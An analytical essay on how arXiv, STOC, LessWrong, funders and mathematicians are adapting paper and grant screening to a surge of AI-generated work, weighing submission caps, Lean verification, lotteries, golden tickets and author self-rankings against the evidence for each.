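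The number of referees has not kept up with the number of papers. Craven expects editors to avoid asking people who seem to produce papers mainly with AI, so the requests will go to the remaining experts. Those experts referee partly because they want others to referee their own papers, and they can't expect that in return for refereeing a paper written by an AI model.

### arXiv's rules

arXiv used to let moderators decide when one person was submitting too much. Over about a year it added general rules, which Gault (2026) lists in a news report for 404 Media:

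- **Late 2025:** the computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already accepted them.
- **January 2026:** new authors need an endorsement from an existing arXiv author. An academic email address used to be enough.
- **May 2026:** arXiv can ban people who submit careless AI-generated work for a year.
- **October 2026:** each person can submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at once.

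The 2025 rule targets types of paper that AI makes especially easy to produce. The Decoder reports that review articles used to be rare and good, but that many of the new ones were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv uses a detection program and reader complaints to find papers that break its rules. CERN Courier reports that some suspended authors can return only with work that has passed peer review, and that arXiv typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. Rejection rates have risen, and the number of submissions held for a closer look has risen faster.

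The October cap counts each paper against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. A rejected paper still counts as one of the two allowed submissions, because moderators had to spend time on it. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and one month is a short trial. If submissions grow 40% a year, that growth would offset a 5% cut in under two months.

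Data on how long papers wait for moderation would test the cap better than the total number of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that Gault quotes that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks. If the cap mostly stops those authors, the delays could shrink even while submissions rise.

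Critics doubt that the cap will stop them. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, can do the same. The cap then restricts submitters such as a student posting several thesis chapters or a laboratory that finishes three papers at once. Avasthi would prefer arXiv to check papers with software and give quicker treatment to those that link their claims to data and code.

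Avasthi also argues that counting rejected papers toward the cap will make authors censor themselves. Unconventional papers are more likely to be rejected, so authors have a reason to use their limited places on safer ones. But few outsiders write more than two papers a month, so the cap should seldom affect them. The endorsement rule is a bigger obstacle, because a newcomer without contacts has to find an established author to vouch for them, which took Ramanujan years, before a moderator looks at the paper.

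### STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* also warns that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the solution, and then cannot answer basic questions about it at the conference.

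The committee therefore adopted several rules as experiments:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human, and reviewers see their names.
- Authors must post the paper on arXiv, and the conference lists all submissions publicly.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

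STOC also lets its committee reject a paper without full review if its main ideas are hard to find in the first 10 to 12 pages. The limits interact awkwardly with arXiv's, because someone with five papers and no co-authors would need three calendar months to post them all under the arXiv cap.

The video is meant to show that the presenter understands the proof. Explaining it takes an afternoon for someone who knows why it works, but anyone else must first learn the argument or risk giving a bad talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers don't have to watch the videos but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

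The signal has weaknesses. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, and a fluent speaker could read out an AI-written script. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording with a question, which would be the easiest way to expose such a speaker. A nervous author, or one speaking a second language, might understand the proof and still give a poor talk. Removing anonymity could also hurt unknown authors. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a paper when they saw an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw a Nobel laureate's.

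By November, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, twice the usual number and slightly more than the top of the committee's range. If each paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 committee members would be responsible for about 50 reviews, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers, although they can ask outside reviewers to help. Watching every video once would take around 700 hours.

FOCS, another major theory conference, has not settled on rules for 2027. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey* is collecting researchers' opinions on possible changes until 4 January 2027.

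### LessWrong, where there is usually no proof to check

LessWrong is a discussion site that publishes a lot of writing about AI safety. Most posts are arguments, forecasts or informal experiments, so moderators rarely have a proof to check or enough data to repeat an analysis.

In March 2025 the moderators published a policy telling authors not to submit unedited or lightly edited AI text. Authors could use AI as an assistant, but they had to add significant value and vouch for everything in the post. They were to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, the moderators suggested spending at least one minute on every 50 words.

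Moderators have to rely heavily on a paper's style because they can't see how long the author spent on it or what the author verified. This should catch people who paste in a model's answer without reading it. It will miss careful imitators, and it may catch a thoughtful author who used AI to improve their English.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have a much better test, but they can't apply it to everything. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group covers one problem, OpenAI published a full or partial solution to about 9% of the problems it tried.

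Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI had been more selective in August. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that people had written up with the model's help, each with a proof in Lean. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a fierce criticism of the release by two computer scientists, reports that in October Lean had checked only 162 of the 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might be wrong. OpenAI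 soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts.

If an expert needed 20 hours to check each of the other 560 manuscripts, checking them all would take 11,200 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The usual signs, such as reputation and style, are little help in choosing where to start, because all the manuscripts have the same author and presumably much the same style.

Readers can still choose by problem, since the problems were already known. Specialists could look for the ones in their own field and would know how much a solution would matter, which makes the release easier to sort than a pile of unsolicited theories. Readers can also use the Lean certificate as a guide, and a counterexample search like MathArena's could weed out some of the false theorems among the rest.

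DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians have had to spend days working out whether the model understood the question before they could assess its answer. They also report that expert "referees" are now prescreening selected manuscripts. They call this a violation of ethical norms because the referees are hand-picked and know what outcome to expect. Prescreening is still sensible as triage, and resembles the quick opinions that top mathematics journals seek. But their objection is a good reason not to treat the referees' approval as independent peer review.

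### What a proof assistant settles

A proof in Lean has a formal statement of the theorem and the steps leading to it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Fortnow predicted in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that tools like this would let referees spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a result deserved publication.

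For OpenAI's August release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking the translation into Lean can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. They must also read the definitions those statements depend on.

A recent example is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

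determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant has some minus signs and the permanent has none. The minus signs let terms cancel, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid in a few hundred thousand multiplications. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100.

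The conjecture says that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of steps that Anthropic's proof establishes, which has this form for some constant *c*:

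exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

The exponent on the right grows very slowly with *n* but without limit, so the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. If *c* were 1, the exponent would be about 1.7 for *n* = 100 and would reach 10 only when *n* had more than 400 digits. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

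Both proofs come with Lean versions, and Aaronson notes that these certify them to a higher standard than journals normally require. The theorem is therefore settled, but people still have to assess three other matters that Lean does not check.

Someone has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, it must exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Without this exception, the statement would be false and therefore unprovable. A subtler mistake would be to define calculations in a way that doesn't let them reuse intermediate results. The theorem would still be true, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would rule out only a weaker kind of method.

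This check covers only the definitions that the final statement uses. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that critics found empty intermediate definitions in the 17 million lines of Lean behind the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such definitions can't make a false theorem follow from valid steps. Aaronson expects sceptics to seize on them anyway, and on code that the proof never uses.

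Lean also can't establish whether a theorem matters. It would certify that 17 × 23 = 391 just as it would VP ≠ VNP, which is important because of its place in decades of research. Experts still have to decide what follows from it. Aaronson, for example, said the result raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. The day after the release, Aaronson could outline both proofs but could not yet explain how they avoid one of the obstacles that had blocked earlier approaches. When a proof is written only for people, readers usually become sure of the theorem slowly, as they come to understand why it is true. Number 10 describes a 940-page human-written manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which the number theorist Brian Conrad has been reviewing for months and which is still undergoing major revision.

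### Do unread proofs do any good?

DeMillo and Lipton think that a proof nobody understands hardly counts as a proof. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which mathematicians read it, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. AI has made proofs very easy to produce, but people have no more time to read them than before, so good manuscripts get lost among the many others. They say that a machine-checked proof people can't read conveys only whether it has been verified.

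They also distrust Lean, the software that checks the proofs. During the summer of 2026, people and AI agents found faults that let it accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. An independent checker missed the errors too. The software therefore needs continued testing, but its faults are a weak reason to prefer human referees, because anyone can rerun every old proof once programmers fix a fault. A journal can't do the same with its old referee reports.

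DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention is stronger, and it applies best to the 560 manuscripts that Lean had not checked. An expert who opens one of those may spend days on a proof that turns out to be wrong, while the only risk with a certified proof is that it is uninteresting. DeMillo and Lipton also insist that posting a file on GitHub creates no duty to read it, which rather weakens their complaint that OpenAI is forcing mathematicians to work as unpaid moderators. But even an unread solution can do harm. They cite Terence Tao's worry that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a problem by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating ones.

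An unreadable proof can still be useful, so DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they say it is worth effectively nothing. If researchers knew only that VP ≠ VNP is true, they could stop looking for a fast way to compute permanents by addition and multiplication. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), similarly welcomes machine-made proofs, arguing that discovering what is true has value even when people can't understand it.

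Another respondent quoted in the same essay disputes that the proofs are unreadable. This respondent calls them badly written, thinks this is almost certainly temporary, and worries more that the institutions that help mathematicians absorb new work will collapse before anything replaces them. DeMillo and Lipton object that a Lean proof leaves out the false starts, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that finished human proofs also commonly omit how their authors found them.

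People can also explain an AI-generated argument after the fact. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for the classic problem of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They said that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had carefully verified the argument, then simplified it. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, calls this work "humanization" and argues that mathematicians should get credit for it, because turning 50 opaque pages into five clear ones is a real contribution.

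Trombetti's website, ProofForum, lets people post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, explain or certify. He has posted some himself without checking every detail. The site could keep several groups from working on the same failed argument, but it still needs readers, who are scarce. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) warns that libraries of machine-checked proofs will grow faster than anyone can read them, partly because AI agents write long proofs and rarely simplify them unless asked. The proposal adds that it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

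DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone to explain it and answer questions. The questions make this a better test of understanding than STOC's videos. The approach would also be manageable for many papers, since 372 talks of 20 minutes each would last 124 hours and each specialist would need to attend only a few. But it tests whether the speaker understands the proof, and a theorem can be correct even if the speaker does badly.

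### Which rules judge the work?

Four of the ten measures below don't assess the work at all, and most of the others assess only one aspect, such as the writing or the correctness of a proof.

| Rule | Does it judge the work? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv: endorsement | No | New authors must find someone to vouch for them |
| arXiv: prior acceptance of some computer science papers | Indirectly | A journal or conference makes the judgement |
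| arXiv: one-year bans | Yes, for careless use of AI | Authors risk more by submitting junk |
| arXiv: two papers a month | No | Rations moderators' time |
| STOC: five papers per author | No | Rations reviewers' time |
| STOC: names and public listing | No | Authors put their reputations at stake |
| STOC: video | Partly, through the author's explanation | Authors do more work to help reviewers |
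| STOC: rejection for unclear writing | Yes, for exposition | Authors must make the main ideas easy to find |
| LessWrong: 2025 policy | Partly, through the prose | Authors must edit and verify AI text |
| Lean certificate | Yes, for correctness | A computer does the checking |

A cap can still raise the share of good papers if the people who submit the most also submit the worst work. Suppose 900 authors send one paper each, half of them good, and 20 others send ten each, 5% of them good. Of the 1,100 papers, 460 are good, or 42%. With a limit of two per author, 940 papers remain, of which about 452 are good, or 48%. The cap removes 160 papers, about eight of them good. If the prolific authors' papers were as good as everyone else's, the cap would leave the share of good papers unchanged.

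## Which changes to screening have evidence behind them?

Submission caps save reviewers time but don't help them recognise a good idea that most of them dislike. Neither does hiding authors' names or using AI to check for errors. Funders and conferences have tried several other changes, and researchers have proposed more that nobody has tested.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It could help work like Paper A in the earlier example, where a specialist sees an important idea but three lukewarm scores lower the average. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually decide by average score and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

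Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members rate each anonymous proposal. Each panel member may cast one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. The US National Science Foundation has proposed its own trials of golden tickets for 2027.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind these schemes on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, it could have given the extra places to the rejected papers with the highest average scores or to those with one unusually strong supporter. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 has one strong supporter, while a paper with 6, 5, 5 and 5 has a higher average.

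Wang measured lone support as the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. The table compares citations over two years for papers chosen by each rule and by a lottery among all the rejected papers.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Average citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
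| Highest single score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing by average score beat choosing by lone support by 7.75 percentile points, and lone support did no better than the lottery. The comparison is slightly biased against golden tickets, because the adjustment removes whatever lone support has in common with a high average. A reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on a paper they had scored very high, and choosing by the highest single score worked nearly as well as choosing by the average.

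But the highest single score seems to have worked mainly because it tends to accompany a high average. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers that had the same average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer whose score reached the estimated acceptance threshold. That paper ranked 0.17 percentile points higher in citations on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

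Funders should be careful about applying this result to grants. ICLR reviewers all see the same finished results, whereas a lone supporter of a proposal may know something the sceptics don't about whether the experiment will work. Wang also had to infer support from scores, and a reviewer who can use only one ticket may know things about a proposal that its score doesn't reflect.

Average citation percentiles are also a poor way to detect the rare breakthroughs that golden tickets are meant to find. If 3 of every 100 papers chosen by lone support rose from the 50th percentile to the very top, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. Wang also couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

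The evidence from Villum Fonden's scheme mostly concerns grantees' experiences. Wang reports that the published study of the scheme used surveys and interviews to examine how grantees perceived risk, and that it does not establish whether decisive votes lead to better research. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* describes interviews with 24 recipients about the grant's conditions. In a 2019 Niels Bohr Institute announcement, the foundation cited another survey of recipients, about anonymous applications.

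More encouraging evidence comes from ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects themselves. Wang cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney, who found that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance. That supports giving informed people some discretion, but it isn't direct evidence for golden tickets, which the directors weren't using.

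A golden ticket costs an outsider nothing, but it helps only if the proposal reaches someone who appreciates it.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, experts reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. This is meant to avoid treating tiny differences in score as real differences in quality. Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded if different reviewers had scored them.

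The simplest funding lottery puts every proposal above a quality threshold into the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that, with a threshold of 6, a proposal with three scores of 9 can lose to one with three scores of 6. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids this problem by estimating how uncertain each proposal's rank is and drawing lots only near the funding line, as *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes.

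The British Academy began a trial of partial randomisation in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applications pass the threshold and enter the draw. Applications rose from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. If the number of grants stayed the same, each applicant's average chance of winning fell by about 45%.

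The share of awards going to Asian or Asian British researchers rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose by about as much, from 13% to 19%, so the main change was probably in who applied. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships to separate the lottery's effect from wider trends. It found about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

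The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to assess the research. The trial's figures are good evidence that a lottery can attract more applicants, but they can't be used to judge whether it funds better work.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a partial lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme for risky early-stage research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, describe the process:

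1. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal.
2. An international jury gives most of its attention to the highest-scoring proposals, but its members can also pick up others, including those on which the two scores differed widely.
3. The jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and judges others "worthy of funding".
4. The board draws a similar number of winners from the second group, using sealed letters.

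The programme has funded 107 of 1,135 applications. Its projects had more varied citation outcomes than the fund's ordinary grants, as one would hope for risky research. But the programme also hides names, offers small grants and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, so the lottery may have contributed little to this variation.

Vingre and colleagues also report that the lottery gave more weight to novelty. Among the proposals in the draw, applicants whose earlier publications combined unusual fields were more likely to win, and highly cited applicants were less likely to. But a fair draw can't favour either group, and the pool was small, so these differences are probably luck. A lottery can stop a jury from applying its preferences again among the finalists, but it can't select for novelty.

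The jury also may not have had the bias against risky ideas that lotteries are meant to correct. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 30 outright winners and 39 lottery entrants answered, so the differences are uncertain.

In the same surveys, 81% of winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants considered the lottery acceptable for this programme. About half of each group also thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. Lotteries may not save applicants much work. In a New Zealand survey that Vingre and colleagues cite, 75% of respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application.

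Drawing lots before anyone writes a full proposal saves much more effort. In 2025, Villum Fonden received 1,207 short expressions of interest and drew 350 to go on to a full application, according to its *Villum Experiment 2025*. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female* (2025), an evaluation of another lottery-first scheme, estimates that the scheme cost 68% less than conventional review. Funded projects from female applicants rose by 23% compared with the previous procedure.

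The two kinds of lottery affect outsiders differently. A draw among fundable proposals helps them only if their work first gets past the panel, where reviewers who dislike novel proposals can still reject it. A draw before review gives every idea the same chance of being read, but about 71% of the ideas sent to Villum Fonden went no further.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers can't easily see, such as which result surprised them and which they had to rescue. Asking authors to rate their own papers would invite exaggeration, but an author asked to rank several submissions can't put them all first.

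At ICML 2023, 1,342 authors ranked their own submissions before seeing any reviews. Su, Collina and colleagues later found citation records for 1,527 of these papers (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025). Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received 20 citations on average, twice as many as the ones they ranked lowest.

Su and colleagues then compared the authors' rankings with the reviewers' scores.

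| Average citations | Author's first choice | Author's last choice | Author's highest-scored paper | Author's lowest-scored paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the same authors' other submissions. If that paper counts once in each comparison of the 280 authors' papers, leaving it out would reduce the gap for self-rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and increase the gap for reviewers' scores from 8 to about 11. Reviewers' scores would then look at least as good as self-rankings.

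The result for rejected papers is more convincing, and more useful for finding false rejections. It doesn't depend on any single paper, and reviewers' scores barely separated the more cited papers from the less cited ones. But authors may have done more to promote the papers they preferred, which would bring in extra citations. Su and colleagues checked that early preprints and self-citations didn't explain the result, but promotion can take other forms.

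They also report that 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations had been ranked first by an author. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because an author with two papers ranks half of them first, and a paper counted if any one of its authors had ranked it first.

### When is honest ranking in an author's interest?

Authors had no reason to lie about how they ranked their papers in 2023 because the rankings didn't affect decisions. To use rankings in decisions, a conference could apply the Isotonic Mechanism, which *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested on the same data. The mechanism changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them match the author's order. If an author ranks A above B but reviewers give A a 5 and B a 7, both papers get a 6.

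Suppose A is better, and reviewers give it an 8 and B a 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged. If the author lies and ranks B first, both papers get a 6. The total is 12 either way, so lying only moves the scores closer together.

This hurts the author if an outstanding paper is worth much more to them than two average ones. For instance, if a paper's value to its author is the square of its score, honesty is worth 64 + 16 = 80 and lying is worth 36 + 36 = 72. The mathematical guarantee of honesty assumes that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the last.

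But if the conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6 and the author only wants as many acceptances as possible, lying gets two papers accepted instead of one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, acknowledge this problem and describe others. A professor might favour a paper by a student who is about to graduate, or authors might submit weak papers just to have something to rank last.

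They therefore propose using the adjusted scores mainly to tell area chairs which papers need another look. ICML 2026 began a trial in which the rankings matter, and the team expected to report results later in the year.

An outsider with one paper has nothing to rank, and only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 had at least two submissions, although 77% of papers had at least one such author. The adjustment also helps prolific authors more. It reduced the average squared error in scores by 15% for authors with two papers and by 54% for the two authors who had 17. Splitting long lists into shorter ones by topic makes the benefit more even, but it doesn't help someone with a single paper.

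### Asking authors to do more of the checking

Other proposals would make authors give reviewers something easier to check than a long manuscript. Most are untested as screening rules.

An editor could ask for the easiest test that would probably expose a false claim. Fortnow similarly asks people who claim that P equals NP to break an encryption challenge. If 95% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones would pass a test, a pass would raise the chance that a claim is sound from 0.5% to about 9%. This is probably the fairest option for an unknown author, because a test result doesn't depend on who produced it. But some good theories don't yet have an easy test, and nobody has measured how such requests from editors would work in practice.

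A **live explanation** would test whether authors understand their own paper. Reviewers could ask questions, which STOC's recorded videos don't allow. Like the videos, though, it puts nervous authors and people speaking a second language at a disadvantage. It also reveals who the author is, and it has not been tested as a way to decide which papers deserve a full review.

**Deposits** would discourage people from sending large numbers of careless papers. Suppose authors pay $100 and lose it only if reviewers judge the paper careless, which happens to 80% of junk papers and 10% of honest ones. The average cost is then $80 for a junk paper and $10 for an honest one. If reviewers misjudge 30% of honest outsiders' papers, the average cost to those outsiders rises to $30. Outsiders also need the $100 up front, which a company testing an AI system could easily afford.

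Authors could instead **bet** on their papers. An author who accepts an even bet presumably thinks the paper is more likely right than wrong. But many people with bad proofs are confident in them, so a bet would probably be better at discouraging authors who don't believe their own claims than at finding those who are right. No trial has tested deposits or bets as a way to screen papers.

**Disclosure of AI use** could show reviewers which parts of a paper need the closest attention. For example, disclosing that a model wrote the proof of the main lemma and that no human has checked it would be much more useful than disclosing only that the authors "used AI".

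SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, required AI disclosure, but Kretschmer says in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the rule was so vague it was effectively useless. Kretschmer served on the programme committee and considered at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile to be low-quality and AI-heavy. One of them got good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages but missed that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission's authors admitted they had never read it.

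Kretschmer wants detailed, mandatory disclosures. SODA's experience is a good argument against vague rules, but it doesn't show whether detailed ones would work. Authors who broke the rule were rarely punished, and readers tend to rate work lower when its authors disclose AI use. Unless conferences can detect and penalise false statements, a stricter rule could mostly hurt honest authors.

### Leaving prose out of review

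In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes that reviewers stop judging the writing. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief explaining the idea and why it matters, with an appendix of any length containing the methods, data and results. AI models would rerun the code, recompute the statistics and give reviewers a checklist. Human reviewers would read only the brief and decide whether the work was worthwhile, the approach was convincing, and the likely gains justified the effort.

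Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation, and it is untested. It makes sense to have software rerun an analysis instead of asking a referee to trust it. But AI can write a persuasive brief. Kostakos replies that a brief would fail if the appendix didn't support it. That check should catch a false statistic but won't catch an exaggerated claim about why the result matters.

Kostakos also assumes that people are good at judging whether research is worthwhile, but earlier evidence suggests they aren't. Experts overrated AI-generated ideas before seeing the results, and grant reviewers marked down the most novel proposals. The new format could therefore make checking more reliable while giving more influence to reviewers' judgment of what is worthwhile, which is one of their weaker skills.

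The nearest experiment comes from the Dutch Research Council, which awarded early-career grants of €800,000. Half the panelists saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. RoRI's *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025) reports that leaving out the full text had no detectable effect on the rankings. Long proposals may therefore be a waste of effort, but the panelists could also have been relying on the CVs. If so, shorter submissions would help unknown authors only if the reviewers couldn't see who they were.

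### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost to an honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden tickets | Averaging hides one reviewer's strong support | Weak and mostly unfavourable; no good data on research outcomes | Low, but one reviewer must love the idea |
| Funding more runners-up by average score | A strict cut-off excludes good work | Moderate for conference papers, weaker for grants | Low, but ideas that most reviewers dislike still lose |
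| Lottery among fundable proposals | Panels can't rank similar proposals reliably | Moderate for attracting applicants, weak for research quality | The panel can still reject unusual ideas before the draw |
| Lottery before review | Applicants and reviewers waste effort | Limited, but promising on cost | Most ideas go unread |
| Authors' rankings | Reviewers' scores are noisy and miss what authors know | Moderate for predicting citations; no results yet from rankings that affect decisions | Authors with one paper have nothing to rank |
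| Cheapest decisive test | Full checking takes too long | Untested | Low if a test exists, high for early theories |
| Live explanation | Authors may not understand their own papers | Untested | Time, loss of anonymity and possible language barriers |
| Deposits or bets | Careless or insincere submissions | Untested | Money, and the risk of losing it unfairly |
| Detailed AI disclosure | Reviewers don't know what a person has checked | Untested; a vague rule failed at SODA | Honest authors may get lower ratings |
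| Short brief with a machine-checked appendix | Polished prose hides weak work | Untested | Less to write, but little space to explain an unfamiliar idea |
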